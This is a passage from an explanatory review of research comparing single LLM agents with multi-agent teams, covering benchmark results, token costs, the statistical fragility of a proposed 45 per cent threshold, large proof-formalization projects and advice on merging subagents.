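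In practice, the members of a team often see only part of the history, so the two designs can give different results. The table compares them on six benchmarks with GPT-4o mini. AFlow is the same workflow search that Jwalapuram and colleagues tested, and OneFlow is a new one that favours fewer agents with longer instructions. Scores on HotpotQA and DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark, include partial credit.

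| Benchmark | AFlow, several agents | AFlow, one agent | OneFlow, several agents | OneFlow, one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (code) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

With the OneFlow workflow, a single agent matched or slightly outperformed multiple agents on every benchmark. With AFlow, it scored 3.7 points lower than multiple agents on HotpotQA and about two points lower on MATH and DROP, so keeping everything in one context sometimes reduces performance. Both workflows usually beat a single direct answer, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from the procedure rather than from having separate agents.

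Caching made the calculated cost of using one agent lower than using several, by 35 per cent for AFlow and 20 per cent for OneFlow, summed over the six benchmarks. These savings are theoretical, because Jiawei Xu and colleagues couldn't control how OpenAI's servers reuse earlier work and instead calculated the cost with ideal reuse. When they ran the open model Qwen3-8B themselves, one agent took about as long as several: 53.5 seconds against 55.0 for AFlow, and 4.8 against 4.3 for OneFlow.

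One agent can't imitate a team whose members use different models. In a small trial, Jiawei Xu and colleagues used AFlow to design workflows that mixed GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. On most benchmarks, the mixture did no better than the best workflow that used only one of the two models. Xu and colleagues still consider well-designed mixtures the most promising use of several agents, such as workflows that send easy steps to a cheap model and hard ones to a strong model.

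### Ten benchmarks with GPT-4.1

In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result for one multi-agent design. They used their BenchAgent framework to run one single-agent design and six multi-agent designs three times each on 3,302 questions from ten benchmarks in reasoning, coding and instruction following. All the designs used GPT-4.1, the same tools and the same scoring. The single agent got 76.65 per cent right. EvoAgent, which generates its team through an evolutionary search, got 79.70 per cent and led in all three runs, using about 1.27 times as many tokens. The other five multi-agent designs scored between 1.7 and 8.8 points below the single agent.

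EvoAgent leads by about 101 correct answers per run, 65 of them on the reasoning benchmark BBH. The next table shows the benchmarks where the team gained or lost the most correct answers.

| Benchmark | Single agent (per cent) | EvoAgent (per cent) | Single agent's tokens per question | EvoAgent's tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 78.3 | 94.6 | 13,100 | 8,800 |
| HotpotQA | 63.1 | 69.8 | 78,000 | 68,600 |
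| DROP | 90.2 | 94.5 | 7,900 | 5,300 |
| MATH | 67.7 | 62.8 | 20,800 | 65,600 |

On the first three benchmarks, the team was more accurate and used fewer tokens, so extra computation can't explain its lead. On MATH, it was less accurate and used three times as many tokens. A debating team also beat the single agent on HotpotQA, by 66.7 to 63.1 per cent, with just over a third of the tokens.

These results conflict with Tran and Kiela's on multi-hop questions, but the two studies used very different single agents. Tran and Kiela's wrote one short chain of thought. BenchAgent's works in a loop with tools and used an average of 78,000 tokens per HotpotQA question, a lot for a question that needs only a few facts. A single agent that used fewer tokens might have done better in the comparison. Fu and colleagues say that they compared complete systems, so their test can't separate the effect of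 the number of agents from the effects of differences in prompts, search and how systems combine answers.

Fu and colleagues also ran each design once on GAIA, a set of 165 questions for general assistants that often require tools, and the ranking changed again. With GPT-4.1, a team of agents called Jarvis led with 46.7 per cent, while the single agent scored 37.6 and EvoAgent 36.4. Jarvis's lead over the single agent amounts to 15 questions in one run, so it may be partly luck. With Qwen3-32B instead, the single agent scored 30.9 per cent and beat all six teams. *MiroFlow* (2026), which describes a system for research tasks, reports that a single agent did better on GAIA, while a team generally did better on two harder sets of research and expert questions.

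Claude Code, using a workflow that creates agents as needed, scored 66.7 per cent on the same GAIA questions. It also ran on GPT-4.1 and used about a ninth as many tokens as the single agent in BenchAgent. Its software and limits were different, so the result is weak evidence about the value of several agents, but it does show that how a system runs its model can matter much more than how many agents it has.

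### Other ways to match a budget

*PACE* (2026), a review of published comparisons, attributes part of the disagreement between studies to the unit in which they equalize budgets. Tran and Kiela matched thinking tokens on questions that need no tools, while Kim and colleagues matched the number of iterations on tasks that do. In Kim and colleagues' results, teams help when the single agent is weak and hurt when it is strong. *PACE* finds no such pattern in Tran and Kiela's results, where a single agent matches or beats debate at budgets of 500 tokens or more, whatever its baseline accuracy.

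Reading accounts for most of the cost of agents that talk to customers, as it does for coding agents. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) reports that which design wins therefore depends on what is held constant. A team doesn't always read more than a single agent. In *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026), the single agent used about four times as many tokens as the team, probably because its prompt combined the instructions for every role. With reasoning models, the single agent was also slightly more accurate, which the paper attributes to the agent seeing all the roles at once. A manager might reasonably prefer the team here, although a comparison of thinking tokens alone would favour the single agent.

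*At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares a single agent with a team of a planner, a worker and a critic. Both systems get the same number of model calls, and an evolutionary search improves the prompts of both. The search raised the single agent's success rate by 9.7 points and the team's by 11.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the team could use two to three times as much computation, the two systems tied at 73.9 per cent.

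On scientific research tasks, *ST-Bench* (2026) found that some teams clearly beat GPT-5, one of them by 18.4 points. But GPT-5 had only one turn, and those teams took between 1.85 and 4.5 times as long. The benchmark shows how much better the teams did with the extra time, but not whether GPT-5 could have done as well alone with the same time.

The four largest comparisons of single agents and teams, by Tran and Kiela, Jwalapuram, Fu, Jiawei Xu and their colleagues, used models from 2025 or earlier, so their margins may not hold for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. These results give mixed evidence on whether newer models would gain more or less from teams. GPT-5's agents agreed with one another more often than GPT-4o's, which leaves less for a debate or a vote to correct. But GPT-5 also gained far more than GPT-4o when an expert divided the work. A current model may be able to divide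 the work itself, but no comparison has yet tested a model that does so in one context against the same model working as a team.

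## Comparisons on long tasks with tools

Reasoning questions usually contain everything a model needs to answer them. In a longer job, such as researching a company or repairing a program, an agent has to act before it knows what to do next, and every web page or test result adds to its context. This should favour a team, whose members can each read a different part of the material. But the members have to report their findings to one another, and each message can leave something out.

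### Six sets of tasks and five designs

Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, ran the largest controlled comparison on tasks of this kind. They published it in December 2025 and later expanded it from 180 to 260 configurations, each of which is one model running one design on one benchmark. The nine models ranged from GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Besides a single agent, the researchers tested four kinds of team:

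- In an independent team, the agents work separately, and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns subtasks and reviews the results over several rounds.
- In a decentralised team, every agent debates with all the others to reach a consensus.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets agents message one another directly.

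The table shows success rates in per cent, averaged over the models.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Work of a junior financial analyst | 34.9 | 55 | 63.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding obscure information | 31.8 | 21 | 31.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4 | 35.0 | 27.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2 | 44.4 | 50.6 |
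| PlanCraft | Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8 | 17.0 | 28.2 |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | 62.9 | 56 | 62.1 |

The largest gain was on the finance tasks, where the centralised team scored 28 points more than the single agent, an improvement of 80.8 per cent. The largest loss was on PlanCraft, where the independent team scored 40 points less, a fall of 70.0 per cent. Decentralised teams did slightly better than the single agent on office tasks, scoring 66.4 per cent, and on finding information, scoring 34.7 per cent. Every kind of team did worse than the single agent on software repair. The average change over all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3 per cent. The software and command-line results are imprecise because each configuration attempted only 20 problems, which gives a margin of error of about 20 points.

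Individual runs suggest why the results differ so much. To make a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although looking up the recipe takes a single action and every agent can see the inventory. The team used much of its budget on messages about this three-step task. In finance, one agent could study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, and they needed little from each other until the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent went through the same sources one at a time and got shallower results.

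Kim and colleagues describe PlanCraft as sequential planning, but a three-step task is weak evidence about long chains of reasoning. It is better evidence that dividing a task can hurt performance when the task has no separable parts.

The budgets were also less equal than they appear. The researchers gave every design the same maximum number of steps in total, so each member of a team got fewer steps than a single agent. They also say they matched the designs at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But they report that centralised teams had less than a third as many successes per token as single agents, at almost the same overall success rate. This implies that the teams used about three times as many tokens. Part of the gain in finance may therefore come from teams using a budget that the single agent left unused.

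### The 45 per cent threshold

Kim and colleagues derived a rule from these results: adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. They fitted an equation that predicts a system's score from its model's general ability, the number of tools, the number of agents, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. Leaving aside a small term for duplicated work, the effect of adding agents in this equation is proportional to

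0.040 − 0.236b

where b is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The expression is zero when b is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45 per cent. More agents help below that point and hurt above it.

The break-even threshold is very uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which alone could put the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it.

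Kim and colleagues call the loss of benefit their most robust finding because the term for the single agent's score remained statistically significant in their strictest test. But that term shows only that systems in general do better on tasks where a single agent does better, which would be true even if the number of agents made no difference. The term that measures whether extra agents help less on those tasks, the −0.236 in the formula, was not statistically significant in that test.

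Some results also don't fit the rule. Centralised teams gained nothing on BrowseComp-Plus and lost on Terminal-Bench, although single agents scored well below 45 per cent on both. On the finance tasks, OpenAI's models scored 46.5 per cent alone, already above the threshold, but 79 per cent as a centralised team. This comparison is approximate because the study's figures for each company don't quite agree with its overall averages. Chance can also create the pattern behind the rule, since any team looks better when compared with a single agent that happened to score unusually low. It is still reasonable to expect less from a team when one agent already does well, but 45 per cent is not a reliable cutoff for gains.

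The equation predicts scores only modestly well. Its cross-validated R² is 0.373, so it explains about 37 per cent of the variation in held-out scores. An equation that uses only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the coordination measures and the interactions between them add very little predictive power.

The first version of the study covered four benchmarks and reported an R² of 0.513, and of 0.89 when the equation predicted results on a benchmark left out of the fitting. After adding SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, Kim and colleagues concluded that success rates on a new kind of task were difficult to predict. They still report that the equation correctly predicts the best design for 87 per cent of held-back configurations on familiar benchmarks, compared with 54 per cent for an equation based on model ability alone.

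In the first version, they also argued that teams suffer most on tasks with many tools. In the revised version, the estimated effect is less than a third as large, and its sign is hard to reconcile with that argument. The estimate is a negative coefficient on the number of tools multiplied by a measure of efficiency. Single agents score highest on that measure, so the coefficient predicts that they do worse relative to teams as the number of tools grows. On WorkBench, which has the most tools, the decentralised team did beat the single agent.

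### What the error figures measure

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in each run's records, of the extra work that arises when coordination fails. They are not ratios of failed tasks. Single agents failed more than half the tasks, so no team could fail 17 times as many, and the actual ratio is only about 1.1 to 1.3. In the equation, the token-based measure had no significant effect of its own on the scores.

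The contrast between the two designs still makes sense, because an independent team in this study has no vote and no reviewer, so a mistake by any agent can go straight into the answer. The 17.2 figure therefore doesn't apply to self-consistency, which takes a vote. An orchestrator that reviewed the work reduced the rate at which agents overlooked facts they had already established from between 15.8 and 25.2 per cent to 8.3 per cent. Hybrid teams, which had the most complicated pattern of messages, misunderstood one another or clashed over tasks 12.4 per cent of the time.

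Larger teams also put more of their effort into communicating. According to a curve Kim and colleagues fitted to their results, going from three agents to six nearly triples the total number of turns. When they tested up to nine agents with two Gemini models, the weaker model did best with seven agents, and the stronger model's decentralised team did best with fewer.

### Building web applications

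All of those models are more than a year old. In *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), Vals AI, a company that tests language models, compared single agents with teams using two much newer models, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Each system built 50 complete web applications from written specifications. Browser agents then clicked through the applications to test them, and each system's score was the average share of tests its applications passed.

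Each team had a lead agent that could use up to five subagents at once. Its instructions were to split the work, delegate the parts, then combine and check the results. Vals AI ran each model at medium and maximum reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks as it works.

| Model and effort | Score, single (per cent) | Score, team (per cent) | Cost per app, single | Cost per app, team | Minutes, single | Minutes, team |
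|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 77.6 | 84.9 | $1.22 | $3.07 | 12.4 | 11.9 |
| GPT-6 Sol, maximum | 89.0 | 90.4 | $4.82 | $8.54 | 38.4 | 27.6 |
| Opus 5.5, medium | 91.5 | 91.2 | $4.08 | $9.10 | 20.3 | 26.6 |
| Opus 5.5, maximum | 89.8 | 93.2 | $23.77 | $122 | 74.7 | 174.1 |

The teams cost between 1.8 and 5.1 times as much as the single agents. Only Sol's gain of 7.3 points at medium effort was statistically significant, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.3 to 12.4 points. It remains significant after correcting for four comparisons (p = 0.005). The other results don't rule out a benefit from teams. For Opus at maximum effort, for example, the interval runs from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 8.3. Vals AI ran each setup only once.

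This one clear gain came when the single agent was already passing 77.6 per cent of the tests, far above Kim and colleagues' threshold. The two figures are on different scales, however, because an application can pass most of its tests and still not work properly.

Sol gained more from extra thinking than from a team. Raising the single agent's effort from medium to maximum added 11.4 points for an extra $3.60 per application, while a medium-effort team added 7.3 points for an extra $1.85. The team gave slightly more improvement per dollar and took less than a third of the time. But if the single agent's score rose in a straight line with spending, it would have reached about 83.5 per cent at the team's price of $3.07, close to the team's 84.9. Extra spending could therefore explain most of the team's gain, although Vals AI didn't test any effort level between medium and maximum.

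Changing the model mattered more than either. A single Opus 5.5 agent at medium effort scored higher than every Sol setup and cost less than half as much as Sol's maximum-effort team.

Vals AI attributes most of the extra cost to rereading. Each subagent has its own copy of the specification and its own notes, and the system resends both to the model with every call. At maximum effort, Opus's subagents read a median of 224 million cached tokens per application and their lead agent read 17 million, compared with 55 million for the single agent.

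The two models also organised their teams differently. Sol's lead divided the application among parallel subagents within the first few minutes and then tested the result itself. Opus's lead usually began by writing down how the parts would fit together, then sent out builders and testers in successive waves. Because each wave had to wait for the previous one to finish, Opus's teams took longer than its single agents. Even when the software allows five agents to run at once, a team saves time only if its lead finds work they can do in parallel.

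### Research teams and small models

Anthropic's research system of June 2025 beat a single Claude Opus 4 by 90.2 per cent on an internal test, which remains one of the strongest results in favour of teams. Kim and colleagues' centralised teams have the same basic design but gained almost nothing on BrowseComp-Plus. An orchestrator alone evidently doesn't make a system better at finding information, so Anthropic's gain may have depended on a much larger budget.

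Teams of small models can also avoid the cost of a large one. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, compares teams of small models with single agents that use much larger ones. Each team has one orchestrator and a few specialised subagents that can exchange only limited messages. On tasks like those in GAIA, the small teams consistently did better than the single agents, even when the large model could use tools directly.

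This result is useful to a buyer choosing between the two systems, and it refutes the idea that a larger model always makes a better agent. It doesn't show how much the team structure contributed, because the systems differ in both models and organisation. Comparing the team with a small model working alone, using the same tools and procedure, would be more informative. In Fu and colleagues' BenchAgent tests, a single Qwen3-32B agent beat all six teams on GAIA.

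The same study found that thinking helped most in the orchestrator, and that letting subagents think at length helped little or did harm. The orchestrator's ability also mattered more than the subagents'. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on BrowseComp-Plus, where teams with strong subagents and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with weak subagents and a strong orchestrator. Which agent needs the stronger model probably depends on whether the hard part of a job is planning the search or reading the results.

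### Teams that learn to cooperate

Most of these teams consist of models that receive instructions about working together but no special training for it. Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, train the agents as a team. They use a form of reinforcement learning in which the language models are the actors, which choose what to do and say, and another network is the critic, which estimates how much reward the team will eventually earn. After each turn, the training program calculates the advantage of what the agents just did:

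A = r + γV′ − V

Here r is any reward received on that turn, V and V′ are the critic's estimates before and after the turn, and γ is a number up to one that reduces the weight of later rewards.

In one of their tasks, two agents in Minecraft start on opposite sides of a damaged bridge and must make it safe to cross. Suppose one agent tells the other which section it has repaired, and the critic's estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.6. If there is no reward yet and γ is 1, the advantage is 0.2, so training makes similar messages more likely. With only a reward at the end, the agents would have no direct indication of which messages had helped.

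Each agent also uses a small network to keep a running estimate of the state of the task and its partner's next action. During training, this network learns from the full record of the game, including facts the agent couldn't see. After training, the system drops the critic, and each agent relies on its own history and estimate.

The method did better than simpler actor-critic training in Minecraft, web searches and tasks with tools, especially when the agents worked over many turns. Cooperation is therefore partly a skill that models can learn. This matters because untrained groups often fail to share decisive facts, as in Anthropic's experiment with divided evidence. But both methods trained teams, so researchers would also have to train a single agent on the same tasks, with the same amount of computation, to find out whether a team is worth having.

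Training can also teach a model when to delegate, as it did for Sun and colleagues' context-folding agent. Tests may therefore underestimate what teams can do if the teams are untrained, and what a single agent can do if it has never learned to manage its context.

### Large projects in mathematics and software

The largest agent teams of 2026 worked on jobs that would take one agent a very long time. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of agents, directed by one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than two. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) covers a longer proof, that of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building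 blocks of finite symmetry and takes about 15,000 pages to prove by hand. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, produced a computer-checked version in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

Work of this kind suits a team of agents unusually well. Mathematicians had already proved both theorems, so the agents could follow existing proofs, and a long proof consists of many smaller results that different agents can work on at once. Once a proof checker accepts a result, the next agent needs only its formal statement, so very little information is lost in a handoff.

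These projects show that dozens of agents can work productively on one job for weeks and save a great deal of time. If 40 agents had worked without a break for 24 days, one agent at the same pace would have needed 960 days, or more than two and a half years. But neither project tested a single agent on the same theorem with the same tools, so we don't know whether one agent could have finished. It could in principle have proved the results one after another, saving each accepted result to a file instead of holding the whole proof in its context.

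Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, argues that extra agents add more speed than ability, and that their contribution to solving harder problems shrinks quickly. He acknowledges that there is little experimental data so far. The introduction to his essay mentions a difficult case for this view: OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The solution is widely attributed to a large swarm of agents and, unlike the two projects above, involved an unsolved problem. But crediting the swarm with greater ability would require knowing how far a single agent with the same model and a comparable budget would have got.

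Large teams of agents are also writing software. Willison describes an official emulator of Amazon's cloud services, written by a "huge swarm of agents", that received 29,684 commits (saved sets of changes) in its first three weeks, or about one a minute. The number of commits is a better measure of activity than of progress.

Adding agents usually increases the total number of tokens used. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) gave eight programming tasks to teams of 1 to 32 agents running a Kimi K2 model. The average number of tokens per agent was lowest at about eight agents, which they treat as the most efficient size. But the total kept rising as the team grew, so a single agent used the fewest tokens overall. For example, if one agent used 100,000 tokens and eight agents used 60,000 each, the average would fall by 40 per cent while the total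 rose almost fivefold. Neither count measures the quality of the finished software or how soon it was ready.

### Folding subagents back into one agent

Many companies build agents that resemble their organisation charts, with one subagent for invoices, another for deliveries and another for returns. Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026) advises developers to combine many of these subagents into a single agent that loads skills for particular jobs only when it needs them. In comparisons at several companies, Anthropic found that this design frequently produced better work than either a team of subagents or one enormous prompt, and often cost less and responded faster. At one company, a dozen specialist subagents had made customer service slow and inconsistent in tone.

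KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German summary of Anthropic's advice against subagent sprawl, lists the usual problems. Handoffs lose details and take time. Different departments build overlapping subagents and add contradictory rules to shared instructions. Each department tests only its own subagent, so nobody measures whether the whole system works. One customer's agent became roughly twice as fast after the change.

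Shopping is a clear example of work that belongs in one context, because the basket, the budget, the customer's preferences and the state of the order all affect what the agent should do next. 智东西's *Anthropic“开源”电商Agent* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's design for shopping agents, explains that separate subagents would have to keep passing this information to one another, which would use more tokens, take more time and lose context.

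Anthropic still recommends subagents when tests show that a full context is making a single agent worse, when several tasks can run in parallel in fresh contexts that the system can later discard, or when one agent keeps choosing the wrong tools or has conflicting instructions. According to KIberblick, agents tend to choose tools less well once a prompt defines more than 30 to 50 of them. Anthropic also advises dividing work by the information it needs instead of by subject. For example, a reviewer meant to see only the finished product can have its own context, but two specialists who constantly need the same records should usually share one.

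Coding offers many suitable side tasks. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of an agent that is adding a feature to a large program and needs to learn how an existing service handles logins. A subagent can read the relevant files and report the answer without filling the main context with their contents, and it doesn't need to know much about the new feature.

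The evidence behind this advice is weaker than that in the controlled studies. Anthropic doesn't name its customers, and the article also promotes the company's migration tools. But Anthropic charges by the token, so it has little to gain from telling customers to use fewer tokens.

In *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems* (2024), Neubig makes a similar case based on his work on OpenHands, a system for building software agents. He describes a programming team with separate agents for planning, reproducing a fault, locating it, editing the code and checking the repair. The checker can't search for the fault when it needs to, because only the locator has the right tools. OpenHands instead gave one agent general tools for writing code, running it and browsing the web. Neubig makes an exception for agents that hold privileged information or act for different people.

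Merging agents can also break working behavior. In an example from KIberblick, a customer-support agent became faster after the change but answered a question about a delivery date without looking it up, a step the delivery specialist had taken. Anthropic therefore suggests starting with about ten test cases with known good results, then merging one subagent at a time and checking each case for changes. It also recommends running every case more than once, because in one example a new fault appeared in only one of two runs.
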